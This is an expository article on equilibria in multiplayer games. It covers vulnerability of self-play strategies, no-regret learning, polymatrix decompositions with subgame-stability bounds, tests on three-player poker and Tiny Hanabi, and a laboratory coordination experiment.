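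*On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) quotes Robert Aumann as saying that two-player zero-sum games are among the few places in the social sciences with "a fairly sharp, unique prediction". Bailey shows that multiple equilibria are common in zero-sum games where each player's payoff is the total from separate two-player contests, although he allows a strategy to be any list of numbers, not just a set of probabilities.

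### A third player

With three players, a constant sum is no longer enough to guarantee Row's equilibrium payoff. Row's loss equals the combined gain of the other two players, and the equilibrium condition limits only what each of them can gain by switching strategies alone. It doesn't limit what they gain by switching together, or what one gains from the other's switch.

Ganzfried and colleagues give a simple reason why the guarantee does not extend to three-player zero-sum games. Adding a dummy player, who makes no choices and receives minus the total of the other two payoffs, turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. In the driving game, the dummy would get −2 when the drivers choose the same side and 0 when they don't. Both drivers keeping left is still an equilibrium, and Row still loses 1 if Column moves to the right. Column also loses 1, and the dummy gains 2.

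The guarantee can also fail when all three players can act and have the same options and payoffs. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a majority vote in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same kind of game in the 1940s to show how different three-player zero-sum games are from two-player ones.

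| Row's choice | Both others choose 0 | The others split | Both others choose 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| **1** | −1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would be in the minority and get −1. If just one opponent switches to 1, Row's payoff rises from 0 to 1/2. If both switch, Row's payoff falls to −1 and they gain 1/2 each. Row's vulnerability in this equilibrium is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1.

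Everyone choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability is also an equilibrium. Against two opponents who do this, either choice gives Row 0 a quarter of the time, 1/2 half the time and −1 a quarter of the time, an average of 0. If both opponents always choose 0, Row still chooses at random, so it gets 0 half the time, when it matches them, and −1 the other half. Row's expected payoff falls to −1/2, and no other opponents could lower it further, so the vulnerability is 1/2.

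Row cannot do better than this. If Row chooses 0 with probability a, Row's expected payoff is −a when both opponents choose 1 and −(1 − a) when both choose 0. The lower of these payoffs is never above −1/2, so −1/2 is the maximin value. Row can therefore avoid half of the pure equilibrium's vulnerability but none of the coin-tossing equilibrium's.

### No strategy that secures an equal share

A player might settle for breaking even, which Ge and colleagues call an equal share. In a game that treats all n players alike and whose payoffs always sum to C, an equal share is an average payoff of at least C/n. The payoffs in the majority vote sum to 0, so an equal share is 0.

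In a two-player game that treats both players alike and pays out a total of 0, each player can guarantee an equal share, which is 0. Neither can guarantee more, because then both could, and the total would exceed 0. In the majority vote, however, the most Row can guarantee is −1/2.

Ge and colleagues prove two results about how favourable the opponents must be for an equal share to be possible. Proposition 4.1 covers opponents who use fixed strategies that may differ from one another. In some games, the player then can't get an equal share even if it knows those strategies in advance. Their example reverses the majority vote, so that whoever is in the minority gets 1 and those in the majority each get −1/2. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the player joins a majority whatever it chooses and gets −1/2. The opponents only need to choose differently, which they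 can do without communicating or sharing any randomness.

In Proposition 4.2, all the opponents use the same strategy, but Row has to choose before knowing what it is. The majority vote shows why this still isn't enough. If Row chooses 0 with probability a and both opponents independently choose 0 with probability p, Row's expected payoff simplifies to

(2p − 1)(a − p).

If Row knows p, Row can copy the opponents by setting a equal to p, which gives exactly 0. Row can often do better by always making the opponents' more frequent choice. But if Row must choose a before knowing p, the opponents may both always choose 0 or both always choose 1, and one of these cases gives Row −1/2 or less. So every fixed strategy fails against some opponents, even when all the opponents play alike.

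Choosing first therefore lowers Row's payoff by 1/2 in this game, whereas in a two-player constant-sum game it makes no difference. Von Neumann's theorem relies on each side's expected payoff changing linearly with its probabilities. Here the two opponents draw separately with the same probability, so p appears squared in the formula. If they could share a single coin toss and both choose 0 on heads and 1 on tails, they would in effect be one player, and the theorem would apply again. Row would then get −1/2 on average, even after learning their plan.

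Ge and colleagues conclude that a player who wants an equal share has to learn how its opponents behave, and argue that this is realistic on a large gaming site, where random players meet at each table. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a player's expected payoff in an n-player game against random members of a pool of N differs by at most 2(n − 2)²/N from its expected payoff when every opponent uses the pool's average strategy. For four-player mahjong with 10,000 users, the difference is at most 0.0008. The pool's average strategy is also unlikely to change quickly in response to one newcomer. The argument is weaker at a table of regulars, who can adapt to a newcomer and may play differently from one another.

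To test self-play, Ge and colleagues fixed both opponents in the majority vote at 49% for option 0 and 51% for option 1. The best response is to choose 1 every time, which earns about 0.01 per game, while always choosing 0 loses about 0.01. Of 100 self-play runs from a random start, 52 ended at 0 and the rest at 1. Runs that started from a copy of the opponents' strategy did only slightly better, with 42% to 50% ending at 0, depending on how strongly the researchers penalised moving away from that copy. An algorithm that trained directly against the fixed opponents chose 1 every time.

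The other experiment produced a much larger loss than 0.01. Thirty players each choose A, B or C. If more than a fifth choose A, B beats both other options and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats both others and B beats A. Everyone choosing C is an equilibrium, and every version of self-play ended there. Against opponents who mostly chose A and B, choosing C lost an average of 12.67 per game, while the best response won 1. In the worst case, all 29 opponents choose A and each collects 1 from the lone C player, so the vulnerability is 29.

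Ge and colleagues designed the game and picked the opponents to make self-play fail, so the experiments don't show how common such failures are. But the opponents neither adapted nor worked together, so the problem doesn't depend on either.

### Poker with three players

Poker is a better test because nobody designed it to make equilibrium strategies fail. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) analyses a version with only four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The players then act in turn, and each may check or bet one more chip. Once somebody bets, the others must match the bet (call) or give up the hand (fold). The remaining player with the highest card wins the pot.

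Szafron and colleagues found a large family of equilibria by studying the output of a learning algorithm, then proved the result algebraically. Player 1 always checks first in all of them. The table gives the average chips won or lost per 96 hands in two of these equilibria, where Player 3's strategy is the same.

| Player 2's play after player 1 checks | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
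| Always check | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Bet half the time with a 4 and a quarter of the time with a 2 | −3 | −2 | +5 |

By betting more, player 2 moves a chip from player 1 to player 3 every 96 hands without changing its own result. Suppose player 2 holds the 4. If player 2 bets, player 3 folds, and player 1 calls half the time when holding the 3 and loses an extra chip. If player 2 checks, player 3 bluffs half the time when holding the 2 and loses an extra chip when player 2 calls. Player 1 is as likely to hold the 3 as player 3 is to hold the 2, so betting and checking are worth the same to player 2.

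Player 2 can't bet only with the 4, because player 1 would then stop calling with a 3. To keep calling and folding equally good for player 1, player 2 has to bluff with the 2 half as often as it bets with the 4. Counting over the six ways to deal the other cards shows that these bluffs also cost player 2 nothing and give back half of what the bets with the 4 took from player 1. The other half is the chip that player 1 loses per 96 hands.

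Player 1 therefore has a vulnerability of at least 1/96 of a chip per hand when player 2 starts out always checking. This amount is small, but ruling out unreasonable opponents doesn't remove it, because player 2 is following an equilibrium strategy and doesn't have to hurt itself. The switch wouldn't count under Ismail's rule because player 2 doesn't profit from it, but player 2 also has no reason to avoid it. Billingham (2017), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, found the same free transfer in an even smaller poker game when the pot is large enough.

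Equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker are not interchangeable either. In some, player 3 bluffs with a 1, and player 2 sometimes calls with a 2 to catch the bluff. In others, player 3 bluffs only with a 2. If player 2 uses a strategy from the first kind of equilibrium against a player 3 from the second, those calls always lose, because player 2 holds the only card player 3 would bluff with. In Szafron and colleagues' example, player 2 loses 3 chips per 96 hands instead of 2. Both players chose an equilibrium strategy, but together they are not in equilibrium, since player 2 would gain by switching.

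Some equilibrium strategies in the family are safer than others. Szafron and colleagues recommend that player 2 bet equally often with a 1 and a 2 after player 1 checks, and that player 3 never bluff with a 1. If everyone plays a strategy from the family, player 2 then averages at least −2 and player 3 averages at least +4. Player 1 has no such choice because the family contains only one strategy for that seat.

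Ganzfried and colleagues tested these safer strategies against ten programs that students had written for a class, using methods ranging from simple rules to neural networks. They ran ten matches of 3,000 hands for every group of three programs in every seating order. The equilibrium program finished first with a total of 281,000 chips, ahead of the runner-up's 254,000, so an equilibrium strategy can do well in practice without a guarantee. But the field was mixed, and one program accounted for more than half of all the losses. The result is therefore better evidence that the strategy wins chips from weak opponents than that it holds up against strong ones. Ganzfried and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold in other games.

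### Learning by regret, and what training leaves out

Each strategy discussed so far has been part of a Nash equilibrium. Many self-play algorithms have a weaker guarantee, called no-regret learning. Over many rounds, the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or disappears, where regret is how much better the learner would have done by using the best single strategy in every round.

Hedge, the algorithm that Ge and colleagues used, is a standard example. It keeps a weight for each option and chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger for options that would have done better. With well-chosen factors, the average regret shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves it.

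When all the players learn this way, the record of their play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution μ over whole strategy profiles, such that no player would gain by ignoring it and always playing one fixed strategy. In symbols, for every player i and every pure strategy sᵢ′,

average of uᵢ(s) under μ ≥ average of uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) under μ.

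The definition of a Nash equilibrium requires players to choose independently, but their choices can be linked. MacQueen and Wright give traffic lights as an everyday source of such a link. In the driving game, both drivers could keep left when a public coin lands heads and right when it lands tails. Each would always get a payoff of 1, although each keeps left only half the time. Learning agents may switch sides together even without a public coin, because they respond to the same history of play.

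The link disappears when an agent leaves training. The agent keeps only its marginal strategy, which plays each option with its overall probability in μ, regardless of what the others do. For the drivers, this strategy is a private coin toss. If both use it, each has an expected payoff of 1/2 instead of 1.

In a two-player constant-sum game, the players' marginal strategies from a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Row averages m in the coarse correlated equilibrium. Row can't gain by switching to a fixed strategy, so no strategy earns more than m against Column's marginal strategy. Column can't gain either, so Row's marginal strategy earns at least m against any strategy. Row therefore earns exactly m when both play their marginal strategies, and neither player can gain by deviating. If each player has an average regret of at most ε, the marginal strategies form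 a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. By the earlier proof, their vulnerability is then at most 2ε, so stopping training at an average regret of 0.01 risks a loss of at most 0.02 against any new opponent.

This is why no-regret self-play suits two-player poker well. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a no-regret method designed for games with hidden cards. Abou Risk and Szafron point out in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents* that its guarantee of reaching an epsilon-Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games. With more players, CFR is guaranteed only to stop using certain plainly inferior actions. According to Ganzfried and colleagues, that can help in small games but not in full Texas hold'em, where very few actions are inferior in this sense.

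Outside two-player constant-sum games, marginal strategies may not even form an equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright give this example:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays a** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Row plays b** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose training leads the players to choose a together half the time and b together the other half. Each then averages 0.5. If Row always played a while Column carried on as before, Row would get 1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0. Always playing b would give Row −0.5. The same is true for Column, so neither gains by switching, and the joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

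If the two players now choose independently, each following its marginal strategy of playing a or b with equal probability, all four cells are equally likely. Row's average payoff is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25, and Column's is the same. Row could get 0 by always playing a, so the marginal strategies are not an equilibrium. Always playing a would have earned Row 0 during training too. Row gains by switching now only because following the marginal strategy earns −0.25 instead of 0.5.

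Vulnerability doesn't include this loss, because MacQueen and Wright measure it from the payoff that the marginal strategies earn together. Row's coin toss does worst against an opponent who always plays b, which leaves Row with −0.5. Row's vulnerability is therefore −0.25 − (−0.5) = 0.25. But Row earned 0.5 in training, so the full drop is 1, and three quarters of it occurs even with Row's original partner once their choices are no longer linked.

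## Multiplayer games in which the loss can be bounded

With three or more players, the marginal strategies from self-play may not form an equilibrium, and even if they do, they may be vulnerable. MacQueen and Wright looked for multiplayer games in which neither problem is serious. They break a game into two-player constant-sum games, where von Neumann's guarantee applies, and work out how much of it still holds in the original game.

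Rock-paper-scissors with three people splits into two-player games in this way. All three show a hand at once, and each player wins 1 from anyone they beat and loses 1 to anyone who beats them. A player who shows rock against paper and scissors loses 1 to paper and wins 1 from scissors, for a total of 0. Each pair plays its own game, but each player uses the same hand in both of their games.

Game theorists call this a polymatrix game, which means that each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. In symbols,

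uᵢ(s) = Σ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where the sum runs over the players j whom player i meets, and uᵢⱼ is player i's payoff in the pairwise game with j. Some pairs may have no game between them. The number of pairwise games that player i takes part in is written |Eᵢ|, and with n players it is at most n − 1.

Most games are not polymatrix, because one opponent's effect on a player usually depends on what another opponent does. In the majority vote from the previous section, if Row chooses 0 and one opponent switches from 0 to 1, Row gains 1/2 when the other opponent is choosing 0 but loses 3/2 when the other is choosing 1. No sum of separate payoffs can produce both numbers. The driving game with a dummy player is not polymatrix for the same reason, since the dummy's payoff depends on whether the two drivers match.

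A polymatrix game can be constant-sum as a whole even when some of its pairwise games are not. In that case, one can always move payoffs between the pairwise games, without changing any player's total, until each one is constant-sum. MacQueen and Wright take this result from earlier work and then assume that every pairwise game is constant-sum.

### What carries over from two players

Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, proved that the players' marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium of these games form a Nash equilibrium. So if no-regret learners train together and each then plays its marginal strategy independently, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium even though the players' choices were linked in training.

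The proof extends the two-player argument. Suppose training leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium in which player i's average payoff is mᵢ. If player i switched to a fixed strategy while the others carried on, its payoff in each pairwise game would depend only on how often that opponent chose each option. A fixed strategy therefore earns the same against the opponents' marginal strategies as against their correlated play, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium that payoff is at most mᵢ.

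Player i's own marginal strategy is one of these fixed strategies, so when everyone plays marginal strategies, each player earns at most what it earned in training. The payoffs add up to the same constant as before, so a player could earn less than in training only if another earned more, which is impossible. Each player i therefore earns exactly mᵢ, and nobody can gain by switching.

In practice, training stops before regret reaches zero. MacQueen and Wright show that if each player's average regret is at most ε, the marginal strategies form an nε-Nash equilibrium. With three players and an average regret of 0.01, no player could gain more than 0.03 by switching strategies. The factor n appears because the proof adds up all the players' payoffs, so one player's possible gain can be as large as everyone's regret combined.

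Cai and colleagues also show that linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find an equilibrium of such a game, whereas finding one is computationally intractable for three-player zero-sum games in general. But the games they study lack several other properties of two-player zero-sum games. Different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined, and an equilibrium strategy may not be a maximin strategy.

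When a game has several equilibria, training runs with different starting points can also end at different ones. Bailey studied gradient descent, a standard learning rule, in zero-sum polymatrix games where a strategy can be any list of numbers. He proved that the players' average strategies approach the equilibrium closest to their starting point.

### Offense-Defense

MacQueen and Wright use a three-player game called Offense-Defense to show that an equilibrium strategy can be vulnerable in a constant-sum polymatrix game. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each choose whether to attack player 0 or each other. An attack on player 0 takes an amount β from it if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and the same holds with the roles of players 1 and 2 swapped. If players 1 and 2 attack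 each other, the attacks cancel out.

The table shows the payoffs when player 0 relaxes.

| What players 1 and 2 do | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 attacks player 0, player 2 attacks player 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both attack player 0 | −2β | β | β |

The top row is a Nash equilibrium. Player 0 gets 0 and would also get 0 by defending, because nobody is attacking it. If player 1 switched to attacking player 0, it would take β from player 0 but lose β to player 2, so it would gain nothing. The same is true of player 2.

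But if both attack player 0, it loses 2β, so its vulnerability is 2β. Neither attacker has to sacrifice anything. Player 1 still gets 0 if it switches first, and player 2 then gets β whether or not it follows. Once both have switched, each gets β more than in the equilibrium.

Player 0 could have avoided the whole loss by defending, which guarantees a payoff of 0, the same as its equilibrium payoff. But in training against opponents who attack each other, relaxing and defending both give 0, so training does not favor defending.

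### Subgame stability

The trouble in Offense-Defense comes from an incentive that is offset in the full game. In the pairwise game between players 0 and 1, player 1 could gain β by attacking the relaxed player 0. In the full game, it holds back only because it would lose the same amount to player 2. If player 2 stops attacking player 1, that loss disappears and player 1 gains by attacking player 0.

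MacQueen and Wright measure such temptations with a number γ. They call the pairwise games subgames, and a strategy profile is γ-subgame stable if neither player in any subgame could gain more than γ by switching strategy. A whole game is (ε, γ)-subgame stable if every ε-Nash equilibrium has this property. MacQueen (2023) notes in his master's thesis, *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, that Offense-Defense is (0, β)-subgame stable, which means that in any exact equilibrium, no player could gain more than β in a subgame by switching strategy.

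In three-way rock-paper-scissors, everyone choosing each hand a third of the time is an equilibrium. The same strategies are also an equilibrium in each pairwise game, so γ is 0 for this profile, and no opponents can lower a player's average below 0.

MacQueen and Wright's Theorem 4.6 turns γ into a limit on vulnerability. If a constant-sum polymatrix game is (0, γ)-subgame stable, a marginal strategy from any coarse correlated equilibrium has a vulnerability of at most |Eᵢ|γ, even against the worst possible opponents. The proof starts from the fact that the marginal strategies s form a Nash equilibrium, so every pair (sᵢ, sⱼ) is a γ-Nash equilibrium of its pairwise game. Then player i's vulnerability is

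Σ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) − min Σ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ′)
= Σ [uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) − min uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ′)]
≤ Σ γ = |Eᵢ|γ.

The first line is the definition of vulnerability, with each payoff written as a sum over pairwise games. The second line takes the worst opponent in each pairwise game separately, which is allowed because each term depends on only one opponent. For the same reason, opponents who conspire can do no more harm than opponents who act independently. In the last line, each bracket is a player's vulnerability in a two-player constant-sum game. The previous section showed that this is at most γ in a γ-Nash equilibrium.

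In Offense-Defense, player 0 plays two pairwise games and γ = β, so the theorem bounds its loss at 2β, which is exactly the most it can lose. The bound for player 1 is also 2β, but player 1 cannot lose anything when it attacks player 2, because the worst it can get is 0. The bound is loose for player 1 because γ is the largest temptation anywhere in the game, and the only temptations here are to attack player 0.

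MacQueen also shows that in a constant-sum polymatrix game that is (0, γ)-subgame stable, player i's payoff in any equilibrium is within |Eᵢ|γ of the sum of the values of its pairwise games, so its payoffs in two equilibria can differ by at most 2|Eᵢ|γ. Players who use strategies from separate training runs also have little to gain by switching to another strategy. MacQueen bounds this gain by |Eᵢ|γ, although the argument about mixed pairings in the previous section supports only a bound of 4|Eᵢ|γ. When γ is 0, all of the two-player guarantees hold.

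MacQueen and Wright compute γ without listing all the equilibria of a game. For every pairwise game and every pure strategy, they solve a linear program to find the equilibrium in which switching to that strategy would gain the most in that pairwise game. The largest of these gains is γ.

MacQueen also describes one source of stability. He calls a game aligned if a change of strategy that helps a player in one pairwise game also helps it in the others, in roughly fixed proportions. Gains and losses then cannot cancel out, so any large incentive to deviate in a pairwise game would also exist in the whole game and rule out the equilibrium. Offense-Defense is not aligned, because attacking player 0 gains β in one pairwise game and loses β in another.

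### Games that only nearly decompose

Few games are exactly polymatrix, so MacQueen and Wright introduce a second number, δ, for how far a game is from being one. A game is δ-constant-sum polymatrix if some constant-sum polymatrix game gives every player a payoff within δ of the real one, whatever strategies the players choose. Theorem 4.9 then limits vulnerability to

|Eᵢ|γ + 2δ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ,

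where γ measures the subgame stability of the substitute game. With three players, a γ of 0.01 and a δ of 0.02, a player could lose at most 0.06.

The proof bounds the loss in the substitute game, then uses that bound for the real game. Each payoff differs between the two games by at most δ, so the gain from a switch, which is the difference between two payoffs, changes by at most 2δ. A coarse correlated equilibrium of the real game therefore has regrets of at most 2δ in the substitute game, and its marginal strategies form a 2nδ-Nash equilibrium there. If every 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of the substitute game is γ-subgame stable, player i can lose at most |Eᵢ|γ in that game. Vulnerability is also a difference between two payoffs, so returning to the real game adds at most 2δ to this bound.

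The same reasoning gives a bound on what players lose when their choices are no longer linked. The marginal strategies form a 2(n + 1)δ-Nash equilibrium of the real game, so they are close to an equilibrium if δ is small, even though the game does not decompose exactly.

In the driving game, δ is so large that the theorem adds no information. The two players' payoffs add up to 2 when they match and 0 when they don't, and the constant closest to both totals is 1. The best substitute game therefore gives each driver 1/2 whatever they do. This is off by 1/2 in every cell, so δ is 1/2. No player can gain anything in a game that always pays the same, so γ is 0, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1. A driver who keeps left can lose 1, but payoffs in the game range only from 0 to 1, so no loss could be larger anyway.

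Every game has a substitute of this kind, because a game that always gives each player the midpoint of its payoff range is a constant-sum polymatrix game. With this substitute, the bound equals the largest gap between any player's best and worst payoffs. The bound is informative only when another substitute brings (n − 1)γ + 2δ well below that gap.

The bound can also be large for a strategy that is not vulnerable. In the stag hunt, the sum of the payoffs in a cell ranges from 3 to 8, so δ is at least 1.25 and the bound is at least 2.5, but always hunting hare has a vulnerability of 0.

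Vulnerability depends on the payoffs themselves as well as on the players' best responses. MacQueen's thesis gives two games, one of them zero-sum, that have the same best responses and share an equilibrium strategy, but the strategy is vulnerable in only one of them. Similarly, suppose the goalkeeper in the penalty kick also loses 10 whenever the kicker chooses right. The goalkeeper cannot affect this extra loss, so both players still choose each side half the time in equilibrium, and the goalkeeper averages −4.5. Against a kicker who always kicks right, the average falls by 5 to −9.5, and no strategy guarantees the goalkeeper more than −9. MacQueen proves that agents from separate runs have little reason to switch strategies in such games if the matching constant-sum game has a small γ. They can still lose a lot, however.

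### Opponents who also learned by self-play

A bound that covers every possible opponent may be too conservative if the opponents also come from self-play. When S′ contains only strategies from separate training runs, MacQueen and Wright's Theorem 5.3 gives the same bound, |Eᵢ|γ + 2δ, but the substitute game has to match the real one only when learned strategies are played against each other, and it has to be subgame stable only for the profiles that player i's own algorithm can learn.

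In Offense-Defense, this cuts the bound from 2β to 0. Players 1 and 2 attack each other in every exact equilibrium, whatever mixture player 0 uses, so opponents from other training runs would never attack player 0. When such players meet, everyone gets 0. A substitute game that always pays 0 therefore fits exactly, so δ and γ are both 0. This protects a relaxed player 0 only if its new opponents have also finished learning.

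MacQueen and Wright's own example is a card game called Bad Card. Three players each put β/2 into a pot, and a dealer, who always gets 0, chooses which of them receives a bad card. The player with the bad card can call or fold. If that player folds, everyone gets their money back. If that player calls, the two players with good cards each decide whether to call or fold. The player with the bad card wins β if both fold and loses β otherwise.

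This game is not polymatrix, because the effect of one player's fold depends on what another player does. If one player with a good card folds while the other calls, the player with the bad card still loses β. If the other has already folded, the same fold turns that loss into a win, a difference of 2β. In the game as a whole, δ can be as large as β, and 2β is the full range of a player's payoffs, so the bound is uninformative.

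But calling with a good card always earns more than folding it, so no-regret learners gradually stop folding good cards. Once the others always call with good cards, calling with a bad one always loses β, so learners stop doing that too. Every hand then ends with the players taking their money back, so the learned part of the game is trivially a constant-sum polymatrix game with a δ of 0. In this case the smaller bound is closer to the truth even against hostile opponents, because a player who calls with good cards and folds bad ones never gets less than 0.

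### Fitting a substitute game

For a small game, a linear program can find the smallest possible δ, but it needs a constraint for every player and every combination of pure strategies. MacQueen points out that this is already impractical for three-player Kuhn poker, the four-card game from the previous section. Each player has 2¹⁶ pure strategies, so the program would need about 3 × (2¹⁶)³ constraints, or more than 800 trillion.

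MacQueen and Wright instead wrote an algorithm, SGDecompose, that fits a substitute game to a sample of learned strategies. It starts with every payoff in every pairwise game set to 0 and then repeats three steps:

1. For each pairwise game, it computes the best response to every strategy in the sample.
2. It measures two errors. One is the gap between the real payoffs and the substitute payoffs when players from different training runs meet. The other is how much players could gain in the pairwise games by switching to those best responses.
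3. It adjusts the substitute payoffs slightly to reduce a weighted average of the two errors.

For each pairwise game, the algorithm stores only one player's payoffs and a constant, then subtracts those payoffs from the constant to get the other player's. The substitute game is therefore always constant-sum. The largest errors remaining at the end give δ and γ.

The algorithm may miss the best substitute game, but the bound remains valid and is only looser. The sample is a more serious limit, because the calculated values apply only to the strategies in it. A training run outside the sample could produce an opponent that causes a larger loss.

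### Tests on three-player poker

In his thesis, MacQueen first tried the method on Kuhn poker and showed that the full game is some way from being polymatrix. Suppose player 1 always bets. If player 2 switches from always folding to always calling, this lowers player 1's average payoff by 1.5 chips when player 3 always folds, but by 2 chips when player 3 calls whenever player 2 does. In a polymatrix game, the two reductions would be equal. A polymatrix substitute for the game has to spread the difference of 0.5 over four average payoffs, so at least one of them must be off by 0.125 or more.

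With a δ of 0.125 or more, the worst-case bound on the loss is at least 0.25 chips per hand. That is too weak to be useful, since player 3 earns only about 0.04 chips per hand in the equilibrium where player 2 always checks.

MacQueen then looked only at strategies learned by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). He trained 900 strategy profiles from random starting points, divided them into 30 sets of 30, and ran SGDecompose on each set. With three seats to fill, each set allows 30³ = 27,000 match-ups. δ never exceeded 0.0044, and γ never exceeded 0.00025. The resulting bounds were on average 1.40 times the largest loss he found by playing the strategies against one another.

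With these values, every bound is below 0.0094 chips per hand. In the previous section's example from the same game, player 2 could cost player 1 1/96 of a chip per hand, or about 0.0104, just by switching equilibrium strategies. The learned strategies therefore do not seem to have covered the full range of equilibrium play, so an opponent could play an equilibrium strategy that falls outside the sample.

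MacQueen and Wright repeated the test on three-player Leduc poker, which uses eight cards in four ranks and two suits. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round follows. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second. Players can face 25,800 distinguishable decision points, compared with 48 in Kuhn poker.

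They used CFR+, a faster version of CFR, and again trained 900 profiles in 30 sets of 30. The table compares the results for the two games. Measured vulnerability is the largest loss a strategy suffered against the others in its set.

| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average δ | 0.0037 | 0.009 |
| Largest δ | 0.0044 | 0.021 |
| Average γ | 0.00015 | 0.004 |
| Largest γ | 0.00025 | 0.009 |
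| Bound divided by measured vulnerability, average | 1.40 | 2.51 |
| Bound divided by measured vulnerability, range | 1.06 to 1.92 | 1.89 to 3.05 |

With three players, the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 chips per hand in Leduc poker when γ and δ take their average values. The measured vulnerability was roughly a hundredth of a chip in a game where a single bet is 2 or 4 chips, so separately trained agents could replace one another with almost no loss.

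The strategies were also close to equilibrium. No player could gain more than 0.013 chips by switching strategies in any CFR+ run, or more than 0.017 chips in any of the 30 plain CFR runs after 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers had believed that CFR does not get near an equilibrium in this game because Abou Risk and Szafron had found a possible gain of 0.130 chips after 100 million rounds.

The new opponents in these tests were not very different from the old ones. MacQueen and Wright measured how much two profiles differ in the hands they produce, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In Leduc poker, the most different pair in a set scored 0.22 on average. The set with the highest score, 0.26, also had the highest vulnerability, so a more varied group of opponents might have caused larger losses. The tests did not include opponents trained to exploit the learned strategies,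 which a worst-case test would include.

### Tiny Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright tested whether δ and γ are high in a game where self-play is known to fail. They used a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to give each other hints. The hand dealt is A or B with equal probability. Only player 1 sees the hand, and can then send one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 then each choose a or b. All three players get 1 if both choices match the hand and 0 otherwise.

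Either signal can stand for either hand, so there are two equally good conventions. Of 30 training runs with CFR, some settled on one convention and some on the other. When agents with different conventions played together, they misread the signals. The vulnerability was about 1, the entire payoff they earned in training.

The best substitute game had a δ of 0.5 and a γ of about 0, which gives a bound of 1. MacQueen and Wright note that this matches the measured vulnerability, but the match is a weak test because the substitute game paid everyone 0.5 whatever happened, as in the driving game. The bound therefore adds nothing to the fact that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The more useful finding is that no constant-sum polymatrix game fits Tiny Hanabi better than one in which the players' choices don't matter. This makes sense because the players in Tiny Hanabi have no conflict, so a sum of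 two-player contests cannot describe their game.

### The Texas hold 'em conjecture

Self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer no-limit Texas hold 'em without any guarantee that their strategies would perform well against new opponents. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players, both professionals and self-play programs, stay in a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable constant-sum polymatrix game. If so, δ and γ would be low for the strategies these players use, even if both are high for the game as a whole.

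The poker tests make this plausible. In Kuhn poker, δ was at least 28 times smaller among learned strategies than in the full game. A natural explanation is that most poker hands that reach a large pot come down to two players after the others have folded. But full hold 'em is far too large for MacQueen and Wright's methods, and results from a game with eight cards may not carry over. The bound also gets weaker with more players. At a table of six, it is 5γ + 2δ instead of 2γ + 2δ, so γ would have to be smaller to give the same protection.

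The part of the conjecture about professionals has even less support, because all the tested strategies came from CFR or CFR+. A person who bluffs too often or calls with weak hands may play in a part of the game where one opponent's effect depends heavily on what another does. Testing this would require a sample of human strategies, and SGDecompose only works if each one specifies what the player would do in every situation. A record of hands played does not show this directly.

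## Laboratory experiments on people who meet strangers

The poker agents that lost little to one another in MacQueen and Wright's tests had all learned with closely related algorithms. People come to a game with more varied expectations. To test whether people still earn an equilibrium payoff, economists have had strangers play coordination games for real money. The experimenters explain the rules and payoffs to everyone, so the players are uncertain only about what the others will do.

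### A game that depends on the most cautious player

An influential example comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the rules and results in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an "effort" from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each person's payoff in dollars was

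0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

The experimenters then announced the lowest effort, and the group played again, for ten rounds in all.

Any effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Going one step higher would cost a player 10 cents without raising the group's lowest effort, while going one step lower would save 10 cents but lose 20 because the lowest effort would fall. Some equilibria are better for everyone than others, since each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 but only $0.70 if all choose 1.

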